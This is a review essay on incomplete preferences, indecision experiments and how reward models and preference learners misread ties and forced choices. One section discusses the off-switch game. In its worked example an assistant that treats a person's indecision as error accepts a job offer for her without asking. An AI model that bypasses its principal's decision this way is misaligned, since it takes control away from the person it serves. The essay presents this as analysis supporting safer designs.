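In Enke and Graeber's model, a person who has thought about a choice has one best estimate, however unsure of it she is. Suppose she believes that a lottery is worth somewhere between $8 and $12 to her, and her best estimate is $10. She takes the lottery over a sure $9.75 but takes a sure $10.25 over the lottery. The extra 50 cents changes her choice, although she is as unsure as before. She also doesn't want to toss a coin, because it might give her the option she considers worse. Someone who cannot rank the lottery against any sum between $8 and $12 has no such reason to refuse the coin, and she still cannot rank the two options when the sure amount rises by 50 cents.

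The difference is harder to see when the questions come on different days, because she may form a new estimate each time. Suppose two options are equally good and her estimate of the difference between them has a standard deviation of $2. She takes each option half the time. If we add $1 to one, she takes it only 69 percent of the time. An observer could easily conclude that small improvements don't settle her choices, even though she has a complete ranking and always follows her current estimate. A fair small-improvement test therefore has to show her the original and improved versions together.

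A wish to randomize doesn't prove that a preference is incomplete either, since a person with a complete preference may also hedge. In a model by Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), someone with a definite utility function randomizes on purpose because avoiding every mistake would be too hard. Qiu and Ong's subjects paid for a coin toss, which is therefore evidence against the simple best-estimate model but not against every model with a complete preference.

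### Seventy-five choices without feedback

If people have a settled ranking but find it hard to work out, practice should help them. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, tested this with 308 people in Britain and Germany. Each person saw 15 menus of two to four lotteries, five times each, without learning any lottery's outcome during the experiment. On any menu, they could answer "I'm not choosing now". If the experimenters later drew that menu for payment, they had to choose then, with no new information, and lost 50 pence or cents.

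| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Choices fit a strict ranking | 34% | 57.5% |
| Choices fit a strict ranking, ignoring deferrals | 39% | 68.5% |
| At least one direct reversal | 60% | 31.5% |
| At least one violation of transitivity | 25% | 12% |
| At least one deferral | 16% | 15% |
| Average time per decision | 20.7 seconds | 8.1 seconds |

People became much more consistent without being given any new information. Those who became consistent also scored higher on a reasoning test than those who stayed inconsistent, 63 percent versus 58 percent. Dohmen and Gerasimou call that part of their analysis exploratory, but the result is what one would expect if people had been inconsistent because they struggled to work out the answer.

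People may also have become consistent by finding a shortcut. Among those whose last-round choices fitted expected utility, one of the three most common rankings orders the lotteries by their chance of paying nothing, apart from ties. A person can follow that rule quickly and consistently even if it doesn't capture everything she cares about.

To see how much of the variation indifference could explain, Dohmen and Gerasimou treated every lottery that a person picked at least once from a menu as acceptable to her. They then looked for a complete ranking, with ties allowed, that fitted all 75 decisions. Only 34 people fitted a strict ranking throughout. Allowing ties added 46 more, or 17 percent of the remaining 274. Indifference therefore fully explains the inconsistency of some people, but not of most. Fluctuating tastes are another possible explanation even for many of the people it covers,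 since 65 of the 80 who fitted a complete ranking also met the conditions that Dohmen and Gerasimou checked for such tastes.

Deferral did not decline with practice. People deferred between 95 and 100 times in every round. Dohmen and Gerasimou suggest that this may be what Sen called assertive incompleteness, the kind that further thought does not remove.

However, two of their menus point to a different explanation. In the first, one lottery offered a 45 percent chance of 20 and a 30 percent chance of 10, while the other offered a 35 percent chance of 24 and a 40 percent chance of 9. The second menu offered the same lotteries with every chance of winning halved. Under the unanimity rule, this halves the gap between the lotteries in every candidate ranking without changing which one is ahead, so a person can rank the second pair if and only if they can rank the first.

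Yet people deferred 59 times on the first menu and 192 times on the second, which accounts for 40 percent of all deferrals in the experiment. The second menu had awkward probabilities, such as 22.5 percent, and lower stakes. Most of those deferrals probably came from reluctance to do the arithmetic. By the last round, people took 5.6 seconds to defer and 8.2 seconds to choose, so they may have recognized the menus they found tiresome and skipped them. Twenty people deferred on the awkward menu all five times, which shows that a dislike of calculation can be as stable as a missing preference.

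### Discovering a preference or making one

The economist Charles Plott argued in 1996 that people have underlying preferences and discover them through experience. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman answered that people construct their preferences. Dohmen and Gerasimou's results fit both accounts. The people who put off choosing a headset could also have been either discovering a preference they already had or forming one.

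People whose choices became consistent did not always settle on one ranking. Of the 81 people whose choices fitted a strict ranking in both of the first two rounds, only 42 had the same ranking both times. In the last two rounds, 99 of 141 did, so three in ten of those who were consistent within each round still changed their ranking between rounds. If people were discovering a fixed preference, some of them misjudged it even while choosing consistently.

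Someone who discovers a ranking she already has should reach the same one whichever menus she sees first, but someone who constructs her ranking may choose one lottery because it is at the top of the screen, remember doing so, and build the rest of the ranking around that choice. An experimenter could test for this difference by randomly varying the early menus and comparing the final rankings. Dohmen and Gerasimou showed everyone the same first round so they could compare it with the last.

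Other experiments have produced mixed results on how much thinking alone improves people's choices. According to Dohmen and Gerasimou's review, van de Kuilen and Wakker (2006) found that choices moved towards expected utility when people played out each lottery they chose, but not when they only thought about it. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2015) found that choices did improve through thought alone. Hey (2001) gave 53 people the same 100 questions in five sessions on different days and found no evidence that they became more rational.

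### How unsure people say they are

Other studies ask people directly where they become unsure of their preferences. In *On preference imprecision* (Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer, 2015), each subject compared a lottery with a list of guaranteed sums that rose in steps of 50 pence. One lottery paid £35 with a 60 percent chance and £17 otherwise. For each sum, the subject marked whether she was sure she preferred the lottery, sure she preferred the money, or not sure. The sums she marked "not sure" form her imprecision interval. She then drew a line at the sum where she would switch from the lottery to the money, and this line determined her pay.

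On average across the lotteries, 87 percent of the 79 subjects reported an interval. The intervals' average width was £3.73 for the lottery just described and ranged from £1 to £7.15 across all the lotteries. The intervals were usually about a quarter as wide as the gap between a lottery's best and worst payoffs, and narrower when one payoff was almost certain. Nobody earned anything by reporting an interval truthfully, so some subjects may have added one to please the experimenters. But made-up intervals would be unlikely to vary so regularly with the lotteries.

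The switching lines are also evidence of how people complete their preferences. A person who compares worst cases should switch at the bottom of her interval. For one lottery, the average interval was £6.55 wide, but subjects switched only about 70 pence below the middle, which looks more like a best estimate than extreme caution.

The intervals predict some kinds of inconsistency better than others. Subjects priced 14 of the lotteries twice, and their prices changed more for lotteries with wider intervals. Average width accounted for 82 percent of the differences between lotteries in how unstable the prices were. The link was much weaker for individuals, with an interval £1 wider associated with a price change about 11 pence larger. Cubitt and colleagues found little sign that less precise people were more likely to violate expected utility theory in the ways Allais made famous.

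Preference reversals are the strongest evidence for imprecise preferences. Butler and Loomes, in *Imprecision as an account of the preference reversal phenomenon* (2007), used a fairly safe bet, with a 70 percent chance of 24 Australian dollars, and a long shot, with a 25 percent chance of 80. According to Cubitt and colleagues, the imprecision intervals in this study and a later one by the same pair covered between 21 and 28 percent of the range of possible answers. That implies intervals $5 to $7 wide for the safe bet and $17 to $22 wide for the long shot. With intervals this wide, a person can easily put a high price on the long shot and still choose the safe bet. Butler and Loomes's model predicts reversals in both directions, and they found both.

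A later experiment with the same bets, in Chinese yuan, suggests that imprecision is only part of the explanation. In *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024) had subjects choose directly between the bets nine times and measured the range of values over which subjects would leave a choice to a computer. The researchers then simulated the experiment a million times. The simulations could not reproduce how often people reversed, or in which direction, when one random process governed both choices and valuations, but they could when each had its own process. A single settled ranking read with noise has trouble explaining this, as does a single incomplete preference with one completion rule.

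Stated doubt also matches how people randomize. *Measuring decision confidence* (Arts, Ong and Qiu, 2024) reports two experiments that compare them. The first found a close link, but its subjects answered the questions about confidence and randomizing in one sitting. In the second, 293 subjects answered them in separate sessions at least a week apart, and randomizing carried a cost. The median correlation was still about 0.9. People who were 70 percent confident in the lottery gave it, on average, about a 70 percent chance when they randomized.

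Someone with one best estimate should not do this. If she thinks the lottery is probably better, she should take it, because giving it only a 70 percent chance leaves a 30 percent chance of getting the option she thinks is probably worse. Some subjects may have treated the slider as another way to report confidence. Subjects mixed in 34 percent of choices when the slider came before any question about confidence, and in 41 or 45 percent when it came later. Earlier questions therefore explain some of the mixing but not most of it.

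### Observations that would separate the two views

| Observation | A complete ranking that is hard to read | No ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Small improvement, with both versions in view | Settles the choice | Often leaves it open |
| More time and information | The unsure range shrinks towards one value | It shrinks only if she forms a ranking |
| Two conflicting answers, side by side | She endorses one and calls the other a mistake | She endorses both, or neither |

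Cubitt and colleagues' subjects saw all the sure sums at once and stayed unsure over several steps of 50 pence. They could all still have had a best estimate inside that range, and the switching line each had to draw can't show whether they did. Shi and colleagues' design avoids this problem by charging ¥0.10 to choose and nothing to let the computer pick. Letting the computer pick costs a person, on average, half the difference she sees between the options. A risk-neutral person with a best estimate would therefore do it only when that difference was below ¥0.20, so the sure sums for which she did it should span at most ¥0.40. Most subjects knowingly left some choices to the computer, and the width of each person's range shows whether she could have had one best estimate.

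Evidence is mixed on whether unsure ranges shrink with repetition or practice. When Cubitt and colleagues repeated 14 lotteries later in the same 90-minute session, the average interval grew for seven and shrank for seven, and the overall change was about 0.5 percent. Arts and colleagues had some subjects practice with a lottery that had four possible payoffs by making five hypothetical choices and seeing what each option might have paid. These subjects later randomized over a range of €2.67, compared with €3.19 for subjects without practice. Practice made no significant difference for a simple lottery that paid €9 or €1 with equal probability.

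Difficulty with arithmetic does not easily explain the results for that simple lottery. It requires almost no calculation, yet subjects without practice randomized over a range of €3.03, nearly as wide as for the complicated one. Their remaining doubt was presumably about how much risk to take. People could still have a complete ranking if they find their own attitude to risk hard to judge, but then a longer interval and more relevant experience, such as living with the results of real gambles, should narrow the range. If the range stayed as wide after months of such experience, there would be little reason left to think that a complete ranking existed.

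Dohmen and Gerasimou found 494 cases in which someone had chosen differently from the same pair of lotteries in the first and last rounds. They showed her the pair again and asked which lottery she now preferred, without saying which she had chosen in each round. People named their last choice 71 percent of the time and their first choice 25.5 percent of the time, and said they didn't know only 3.5 percent of the time. In 17 of these cases one lottery was plainly better, and in 14 of those the person endorsed her last choice, which was the better lottery. Even for the pair with prizes of 20 and 24, where neither lottery was plainly better, only 5 percent said they didn't know.

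This is the experiment's best evidence for a settled preference, but the last choice was also the freshest in memory, and people who had made up a ranking during the experiment would endorse it too. Dohmen and Gerasimou also cite three studies in which people's choices moved closer to the principles of rational choice when experimenters invited them to revise. Enke and Graeber (2021), in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, report that people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. They may have wanted help finding their own best choice, or they may have had no ranking and welcomed a way to decide. An experimenter could test this by giving half of them the opposite advice. People with a ranking should resist one recommendation more than the other, while people without one should be about equally willing to follow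 either.

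## What does a preference learner get wrong when it treats indecision as noise?

A preference learner, a system that estimates what people want from their choices, usually assumes that they have a settled ranking and sometimes misreport it. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, call the Boltzmann (Bradley–Terry) model the predominant approach. Language model developers also use it to train a reward model, which learns to score answers from people's comparisons of pairs. Further training then steers the language model towards high-scoring answers. The people comparing answers usually have to pick one, even if they cannot rank them.

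### Reading an even split as a tie

A Boltzmann learner infers from an even split between two options that they have equal utility. If the job-seeker chooses the museum and the law firm equally often, the learner predicts that a raise at either job would make her choose it more often, although she may be as torn as before.

The error remains even with data on all three pairs of offers. She splits evenly between the museum (x) and each law-firm offer, but always takes the improved offer (y) over the original (z). In the Boltzmann model, the odds of choosing y over z equal the odds of y over x multiplied by the odds of x over z. Her even splits make both of those odds 1, so a model that fits them predicts that she chooses y over z only half the time.

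The learner therefore has to compromise. Choices determine utilities only up to a constant, so we can set u(x) = 0 and β = 1. By symmetry, u(y) = a and u(z) = −a. With equal data on each pair, the best fit makes each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Per question on each pair, y wins half a choice against x and one against z, so

1/(1 + exp(−a)) + 1/(1 + exp(−2a)) = 1.5.

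The solution is a ≈ 0.76. The model predicts that y beats z 82 percent of the time, but y always beats z. It also predicts that y beats x 68 percent of the time and that x beats z 68 percent of the time, but the true rate for both is 50 percent. Every prediction is therefore off by 18 percentage points.

More data of the same kind does not solve the problem. Pukdee and colleagues prove that fitting the model minimizes the average gap between actual and predicted choice probabilities, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, with each pair weighted by how often people compare it. More data lets the learner find this compromise more precisely, but does not remove the error that comes from compromising. In one of their simulations, where no set of utilities could fit the choices exactly, increasing the data from 128 to 131,072 comparisons reduced the average error in the predicted probabilities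 from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points. When the choices did follow the model, the error fell from 6.9 to 2.8. The estimated utilities approached their best-fitting values in both cases. A larger neural network would not solve the problem either if it still gave each option a single score.

The compromise also depends on which questions the learner asks. The next table varies the share of questions that involve the museum, split equally between its two pairs, while keeping the job-seeker's behavior fixed.

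| Questions involving the museum | Predicted: y over x | Predicted: y over z |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 54% | 58% |
| 67% (equal data on each pair) | 68% | 82% |
| 17% | 84% | 97% |
| 3% | 92% | 99% |
| Her actual choices | 50% | 100% |

If most questions involve the museum, the learner assigns too low a probability to her wanting a higher salary. If few do, it correctly infers that she wants a higher salary but assigns a high probability to her preferring the improved offer to the museum.

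In every row, the learner places the museum job exactly halfway between the two law-firm offers, as if she valued it the same as a law-firm salary of 60,500. If the learner also assumes that utility rises in proportion to salary, and has equal data on each pair, it would predict that she takes the law firm at 65,000 in 99.9 percent of choices, even though she may still be unable to rank the two jobs at that salary.

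### Choosing who gets a kidney

Researchers have run into this problem when trying to teach computers people's moral views. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, the 52 participants analysed departed from their usual answers about 12 to 14 percent of the time on the three controversial questions, but less than 1 percent on the other three.

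The researchers fitted a Boltzmann model to each person's answers. On the controversial questions, people's answers were less stable when the model gave the two patients similar scores, as the noise explanation predicts. The correlation between stability and the difference in scores was 0.43. However, part of this correlation results from the fitting itself, because the repeated answers were among those used to fit the scores, and the model gives similar scores to patients between whom a person alternates.

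The questions also make it hard to tell whether people changed their answers because the patients seemed nearly equal or because they could not weigh one advantage against another. In every controversial question, each patient had some advantages, such as more years of life to gain or a longer wait for a kidney. In two of the three uncontroversial ones, one patient was at least as good as the other on every feature by the usual standards. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), which reports interviews about similar choices, describes a participant who tried giving the patients points but struggled to choose when the patients seemed equal, although someone truly indifferent could have picked either.

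A learner that sees a person only once may treat that day's answers as a lasting view. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each of a person's sessions and compared the models' predictions for every pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80 percent of pairs, compared with 73 percent for models of two different people. When the researchers replaced the person with a fixed rule, agreement was 89 percent, so limited data explains roughly half of the disagreement between models of the same person.

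### Letting people toss a coin

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) let people answer that they were undecided. The paper begins with an invented vote between X and Y. When all 16 voters have to pick one, X wins by 10 to 6. When they can also say they are undecided, X gets 4 votes, Y gets 5 and 7 people are undecided. If each undecided voter counts as half a vote for each side, Y wins by 8.5 to 7.5. For both results to come from the same voters, six of the seven undecided people must have picked X when forced to choose, so treating their choices as coin tosses changes the winner.

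Their first experiment tested whether undecided people choose as if they were tossing a coin. Everyone answered the same 15 questions about pairs of kidney patients, who differed in age, drinking and number of dependent children. One group of 60 had to choose a patient, while another group of 62 could also answer "flip a coin". The table adds up the answers to all 15 questions. For each question, the "more popular patient" is the one who got more votes.

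| | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced to choose | 751 | 149 | – |
| Coin allowed | 581 | 74 | 275 |

The more popular patient received 83 percent of the forced votes. In the group that could also answer with a coin toss, the figure is 89 percent if we drop the coin answers and 77 percent if we split each one equally. McElfresh and colleagues find that neither method reproduces the forced result (p < 0.01 for both). Their test seems to treat a person's 15 answers as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If the groups were otherwise alike, about 71 percent of the coin answers would have gone to the more popular patient under forced choice. So people who would rather toss a coin seem to lean toward the more popular patient when they have to choose.

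Unlike in the invented vote, the same patient won in both groups on every question, but the apparent strength of the preference changed. On one question, the forced group voted 54 to 6, from which a Boltzmann learner would estimate a utility difference of 2.2 for the group as a whole. When the coin was allowed, the vote was 22 to 5, and 35 people chose the coin. The estimate then falls to 1.5 if the learner leaves out the coin answers, or to 0.6 if it splits them evenly between the two patients.

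Someone who can rank two patients may still want to toss a coin. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who differed only in that one had three drinks a week and the other four. When forced to choose, people overwhelmingly picked the patient who drank less, but most preferred a coin toss when it was an option. If every candidate ranking gives at least some weight to drinking less, the unanimity rule ranks that patient first. People may have thought that one extra drink was too small a reason to decide who gets a kidney, or that a coin toss was fairer. A forced choice hides this view too, and a learner could wrongly conclude that one drink matters a great deal.

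### Which explanation of indecision fits best?

McElfresh and colleagues then compared five explanations of why people choose the coin. Each of their models gives a score to each possible answer and makes the probability of an answer proportional to the exponential of its score. In the model where people toss a coin because the patients are too similar, the scores are

- u(A) − u(B) for choosing patient A
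- u(B) − u(A) for choosing patient B
- λ for the coin, where λ measures how readily the person turns to it.

If λ is 1, she chooses the coin 58 percent of the time when the patients have equal utility, and 27 percent when their utilities differ by 2. The other models make the coin more attractive when the patients' utilities are far apart, when both patients are poor candidates, when both are good ones, or when neither patient is better on every feature. For forced choices, the models assume that a person who would have preferred the coin either picks at random or draws again from her other answers.

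A new group of 132 people could choose the coin instead of picking a patient, and another 132 had to pick a patient. Each person saw 40 random pairs. The researchers left out 26 people who never chose the coin. They fitted the models to half of each remaining person's answers and tested them on the other half. The table shows how often each model best predicted a person's answers in the test half.

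| Model | Coin allowed | Forced to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Coin when the patients are similar | 27% | 20% |
| Coin when the patients are far apart | 10% | 23% |
| Coin when both are poor candidates | 8% | 1% |
| Coin when both are good candidates | 21% | 1% |
| Coin unless one is better on every feature | 0% | 2% |
| Standard Boltzmann model | 5% | 3% |
| Random answers | 1% | 5% |
| Neural network | 28% | 46% |

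No explanation fits everyone. The neural network ranked first for more people than any other model but predicted poorly for others, probably because 20 answers were too few to train it. Twenty answers are also too few to say with confidence which of eight models describes a person.

The model closest to an incomplete preference predicts that people choose the coin unless one patient is better on every feature. It was not the best model for anyone who could use the coin. This counts against that model, but it is an extreme version of the unanimity rule. One patient was younger, drank less and had more dependents than the other in only about 13 percent of these random pairs, so the model predicts the coin for all the rest. Someone who cannot weigh one extra dependent against five years of age might still be sure that two dependents outweigh one year. None of the five models allows for a person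 who accepts a range of weights in this way.

McElfresh and colleagues conclude that two of their models describe forced choices better than the standard Boltzmann model does, but the reason may simply be a difference in scale. In those two models, the scores for A and B differ by twice the difference in utility, while in the standard model they differ by the utility difference itself. The researchers limited the weight on each feature to between −1 and 1, so the standard model may not have been able to represent people with strong preferences. The results are consistent with this explanation, since the two models with doubled differences predicted forced choices equally well, while the two based on how good both patients were did about as well as the standard model.

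### How forced answers can make a rational person look careless

A learner also has to estimate how reliably a person follows her preferences. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that forcing her to choose between incomparable options distorts this estimate. In their model she has two utility functions, and when she must choose, she combines them using a weight that varies each time.

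Suppose the law firm's original offer is better than the museum by 10 under the job-seeker's first utility function and worse by 10 under her second. If w is the weight on the first function, she takes the law firm when

10w − 10(1 − w) > 0,

which means whenever w is above 0.5. Let w average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that she takes each job half the time. A raise worth 0.2 under both functions lowers the threshold to 0.49, and she takes the improved offer over the museum 54 percent of the time. Yet she always takes the improved offer over the original, because it is better whatever the weight.

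More generally, let D₁ and D₂ be the advantage of A over B under the two functions. When w varies only a little around its average t, with standard deviation τ,

P(A over B) ≈ Φ([tD₁ + (1 − t)D₂] / (τ|D₁ − D₂|)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This has the same form as a standard model of someone with one utility function who makes random errors. The difference is that the apparent error, τ|D₁ − D₂|, changes from pair to pair and tends to be large when the two functions disagree. The job-seeker therefore looks careful about salaries and careless about careers, even though she has never chosen an option that was worse under both functions.

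Benavoli and colleagues show why this matters for an AI assistant that can act for a person or let her decide. They use a version of the "off-switch game" introduced by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a robot can carry out a plan, do nothing, or let a human approve the plan or switch the robot off. The robot loses nothing by asking a human who never makes mistakes. But if it thinks that she makes mistakes and that it knows her utilities exactly, asking only gives her a chance to choose wrongly. An earlier paper by the same team, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), showed that the robot will leave the decision to a human who makes such mistakes only if it is uncertain about her utilities.

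Suppose the job-seeker works at the museum and an assistant can accept the improved law-firm offer for her. Using the Boltzmann fit from equal data, the assistant estimates that the new job is worth 0.76 more to her and that she would accept it 68 percent of the time. It treats her inability to rank the jobs as a 32 percent chance of error, so it expects a gain of 0.76 from accepting at once but only about 0.52 from asking her, and it accepts the offer.

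Benavoli and colleagues conclude that "the current AI-alignment procedure is flawed from the start" because it forces people to choose. Their model supports a narrower claim, since a learner that accounts for its own uncertainty may still ask the person. They ran 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons each. The robot never asked when it used a single best estimate of the person's utilities, but it sometimes asked when it tracked its uncertainty. Each simulated person had only one utility function, so the result concerns how a robot responds to errors in general.

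The argument also depends on how the person completes her preference. If the job-seeker always compared worst cases or kept w fixed, she would never reverse a choice, and the learner would mistake her indecision for a complete ranking instead of for errors. Letting her say that the options are incomparable avoids both mistakes, provided she recognizes when they are.

### When forced answers are good enough

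Nielsen and Rigotti argue, more reassuringly, that forced choices in simple experiments probably approximate people's tastes "relatively well", because participants in their experiment with gambles said "I don't know" in only about 3 percent of comparisons.

Treating indecision as noise is reasonable if the aim is to predict typical choices. When 3 percent of the job-seeker's questions involve the museum, the fitted model is off by only about two percentage points on average, but by 42 points on the museum questions. A low average error can therefore hide large errors on the few pairs a person cannot rank, and those may be the ones she most wants help with.

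The reply is weaker when the choices are harder. In McElfresh and colleagues' first experiment, people chose to flip a coin in 30 percent of their answers, though not always because they couldn't rank the patients. Nielsen and Rigotti also expect people to find options incomparable more often when the options are complex or differ in several ways, as a language model's long answers often do.

The harm from a wrong estimate also depends on how the learner uses it. If the learner only picks one job for her, a wrong prediction about x and y does little harm, because neither job is worse by her own standards. The same prediction can do more harm if the learner uses it to decide that it need not consult her, or to calculate how much salary she would give up for more interesting work.

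Finally, incomparable pairs may be common among the questions a learner asks even if they are rare among all possible questions. To save time, a learner may ask about the pair whose outcome is hardest to predict. With the job-seeker, that pair always includes the museum, since the model's prediction for the two law-firm offers is further from an even split. The learner would keep asking about the museum, and as her answers split evenly, its estimates for the two law-firm offers would move closer together until they barely reflected her preference for the higher salary.

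## What should a preference learner infer and do when there is no settled ranking?

A preference learner can record that a person cannot rank two options only if the person has a way to say so. Much of the data that language model developers use comes from questions that don't offer this answer or that combine it with a different one.

### Separate answers for "equal" and "cannot say"

On the public website Chatbot Arena, visitors write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed language models and vote. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), they have four options: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. None of these suits a visitor who finds one answer more accurate and the other more useful, and cannot weigh accuracy against usefulness. She will probably choose "tie", as will someone who thinks the two answers are equally good.

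Some formats use one answer for both states. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train reward models on graded comparisons, such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". The middle grade is for people who find two responses approximately equal or are unsure which is better. In their model, a middle answer is evidence that the difference in reward is small. If the middle band runs from −1 to 1, the probability of a middle answer is 46 percent when the rewards are equal and 22 percent when they differ by 2. The job-seeker would give the middle answer when comparing the museum job with either law-firm offer, so the learner would place all three jobs close together, even though she always prefers the law-firm offer with the higher salary.

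Researchers often discard such answers. *DIAL* (2026), a method for correcting language models that judge other models' answers, uses 7,738 records from Chatbot Arena. Its analysis leaves out the 814 ties and 1,494 "both bad" verdicts, which together make up 30 percent of the records. Counting ties as half a win for each side led to the same broad conclusions. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) also drops ties from its main analysis, and warns that this makes differences between models look easier to detect than they are. *TUR-DPO* (2026), a method for training language models on comparisons, keeps ties and uncertain pairs but gives both less weight.

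*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that several hidden orderings predict language models' preferences better than one does. The unanimity rule similarly uses several orderings to represent an incomplete preference. The paper uses jokes that people had compared in pairs, but it drops every answer of "neither funnier", which is where the people's incomplete preferences were most likely to appear.

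A draw may not even mean that the two models are about equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three sets of votes in which 30 to 40 percent were draws. Rating systems usually respond to a draw by moving the two models' ratings closer together. Skipping this step improved predictions of later votes by 1 to 3 percent on average for most of the rating systems, while skipping updates for the same number of randomly chosen votes made no difference. Draws were about a third more likely on very easy questions and on highly objective ones, but hardly more likely when the models had similar ratings.

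By contrast, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* finds a correlation of −0.58 between how often two models tie and how far apart they are. The two results are compatible because this correlation uses averages over hundreds of votes for each pair of models, while Tang and colleagues predict single votes, which depend more on the question. Neither analysis shows how many voters pressed "tie" because they could not rank the answers. When voters tie two correct answers to an easy question, the answers probably are equal, but that may not be true of two long answers to a hard question.

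People also seem to use the tie label differently. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark in seven languages, the share of ties on overall quality ranges from 2 percent for Hindi to 33.5 percent for Urdu. The responses may have been more alike in some languages than in others, but if annotators disagreed about what a tie meant, a learner would wrongly infer a difference in quality. On safety, 95 percent of all comparisons were ties, most likely because both responses were harmless.

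The obvious remedy is to offer four answers: "A is better", "B is better", "they are equal" and "I cannot say". Nielsen and Rigotti gave their subjects these four, and the subjects did not use the last two interchangeably. The next table shows what a learner that has already learned that A+ is better than A may conclude from each answer about the two original job offers. The last row assumes that the person made no error and never takes an option when a better one is available.

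| Answer about A and B | What it shows | What follows for A+ and B |
|---|---|---|
| "A is better" | A ≻ B | A+ is better |
| "They are equal" | A ∼ B | A+ is better |
| "I cannot say" | Neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A | A+ is better, or they are incomparable |
| Takes A in a forced choice | B is not better than A | A+ is better, or they are incomparable |

A person who says two options are equal therefore reveals more about their preferences than a person who is forced to choose between them. A Boltzmann learner nonetheless treats a forced choice of A over B as evidence that A has the higher utility.

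### Learning more than one utility function

A learner that accepts "cannot say" as an answer can build a partial order (a ranking with gaps), or it can estimate several utility functions and apply the unanimity rule to them. Many learners already keep several candidate utility functions, but they do so because the data have not settled which one is right. If the person's preference is complete, enough data will reduce those candidates to one function, or to several that rank all options the same way. An incomplete preference still takes more than one function to represent, however much data the learner has.

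Benavoli and colleagues show how to learn such a set from people who may keep both options instead of choosing one. In a simulation with two hidden utility functions, 100 choices among 60 options were enough to recover the shape of both functions. But they point out that someone with a single utility function may also keep both options because she cannot tell them apart. A learner that assumes two functions will then mistake her inability to tell the options apart for a conflict between two utilities.

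In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) extend preference-based reinforcement learning to people who cannot always rank what they see. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. In the preference-based version, the system first estimates the reward from people's comparisons. Drago and colleagues call their extension comparison-based reinforcement learning. A person comparing two drives by an autonomous car, one faster and the other safer, can answer that the first is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable.

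Each drive has a utility for each of d objectives, such as speed and safety. Let δ₁ to δ_d be the first drive's advantage on each objective. Every answer has a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score:

- first is better: (δ₁ + … + δ_d)/2
- second is better: −(δ₁ + … + δ_d)/2
- equal: α
- incomparable: γ√d · SD(δ) + β.

SD(δ) is the standard deviation of the advantages, which is large when the first drive is much better on one objective and much worse on another. The numbers α and β measure how readily the person gives the last two answers, and γ measures how strongly she reacts to conflict. With one objective and only the first two answers, the model reduces to the Boltzmann model.

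For the job-seeker, let the objectives be pay and interest, with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5. Suppose the law firm is ahead of the museum by 10 on pay and behind by 10 on interest. The model predicts that she calls the jobs incomparable 99.6 percent of the time. If a raise adds 8 to the law firm's lead on pay, the figure is 99.7 percent. For two identical jobs, "equal" is the most likely answer, at 48 percent. The model can therefore distinguish incomparable options from equal ones, which a tie button records as the same answer. Its predictions are also consistent with the small-improvement test, because the raise does not make her prefer the law firm.

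The model does less well with the two law-firm offers. The improved offer is better by 8 on pay and equal on interest, so the attributes don't conflict, yet the model predicts that she will prefer it only 74 percent of the time and find the two offers incomparable 23 percent of the time. This happens because the standard deviation measures how much the advantages differ, but not whether they favor different offers. Drago and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

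The system first finds the utilities and the values of α and β that make people's answers most likely, with γ fixed in advance. It then passes the estimated rewards to a standard multi-objective algorithm, which finds the best behaviour for various weightings of the objectives. For the analysis, Drago and colleagues assume that the designer knows how many objectives there are and that each utility is a weighted sum of known features.

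They prove that if the system finds the best possible fit, the error in its predicted answers has an upper bound that falls with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes four times as many. But with two or more objectives, no model that meets their basic requirements has a convex loss, which would ensure that any local minimum is the best fit overall. A search may therefore stop at a fit that is better than similar ones but not the best. The bound for such a fit has an extra term that grows with the share of incomparable answers and does not shrink with more data. For two objectives, they give a method that avoids this problem.

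What the learner can infer from the answers also depends on the number of objectives. With two, it can recover both, but not which is which or how large the conflict between them is. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives predict exactly the same answers. The learner can always recover the behaviour that is best when all objectives count equally. For other weightings of two objectives, any behaviour it finds is guaranteed to be best under some weighting of the true objectives, but it may miss some good compromises. With three objectives, this guarantee is only approximate for very unequal weights, and Drago and colleagues consider it vacuous beyond three.

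The result about equal weights could mislead a designer. The sum of the advantages can always be recovered from the data because the model assumes that definite answers depend on it. A system that maximizes this sum ranks options the person left unranked, using a rule she may not accept. The model also attributes every answer of "incomparable" to conflict between objectives. Drago and colleagues illustrate it with a simple grid world rather than people's answers.

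### Treating a refusal to choose as data

Where people can simply walk away, a learner can model that as an outcome. Gerasimou (2026), in *Decision Conflict, Power Logit, and the Deferral Outside Option*, gives each option x a positive value v(x) and sets the probability of choosing it from a menu at

P(x) = [v(x) / sum of the values on the menu]^p,

where p is at least 1. The person defers with whatever probability is left over. If p is 1, she always chooses. If p is 2, she behaves as if she compared the options twice, independently, and chose only when the same one won both times. Faced with two equally good options, she takes each a quarter of the time and defers half the time. If one is three times as good as the other, she defers 38 percent of the time. She always accepts an option that has no rival.

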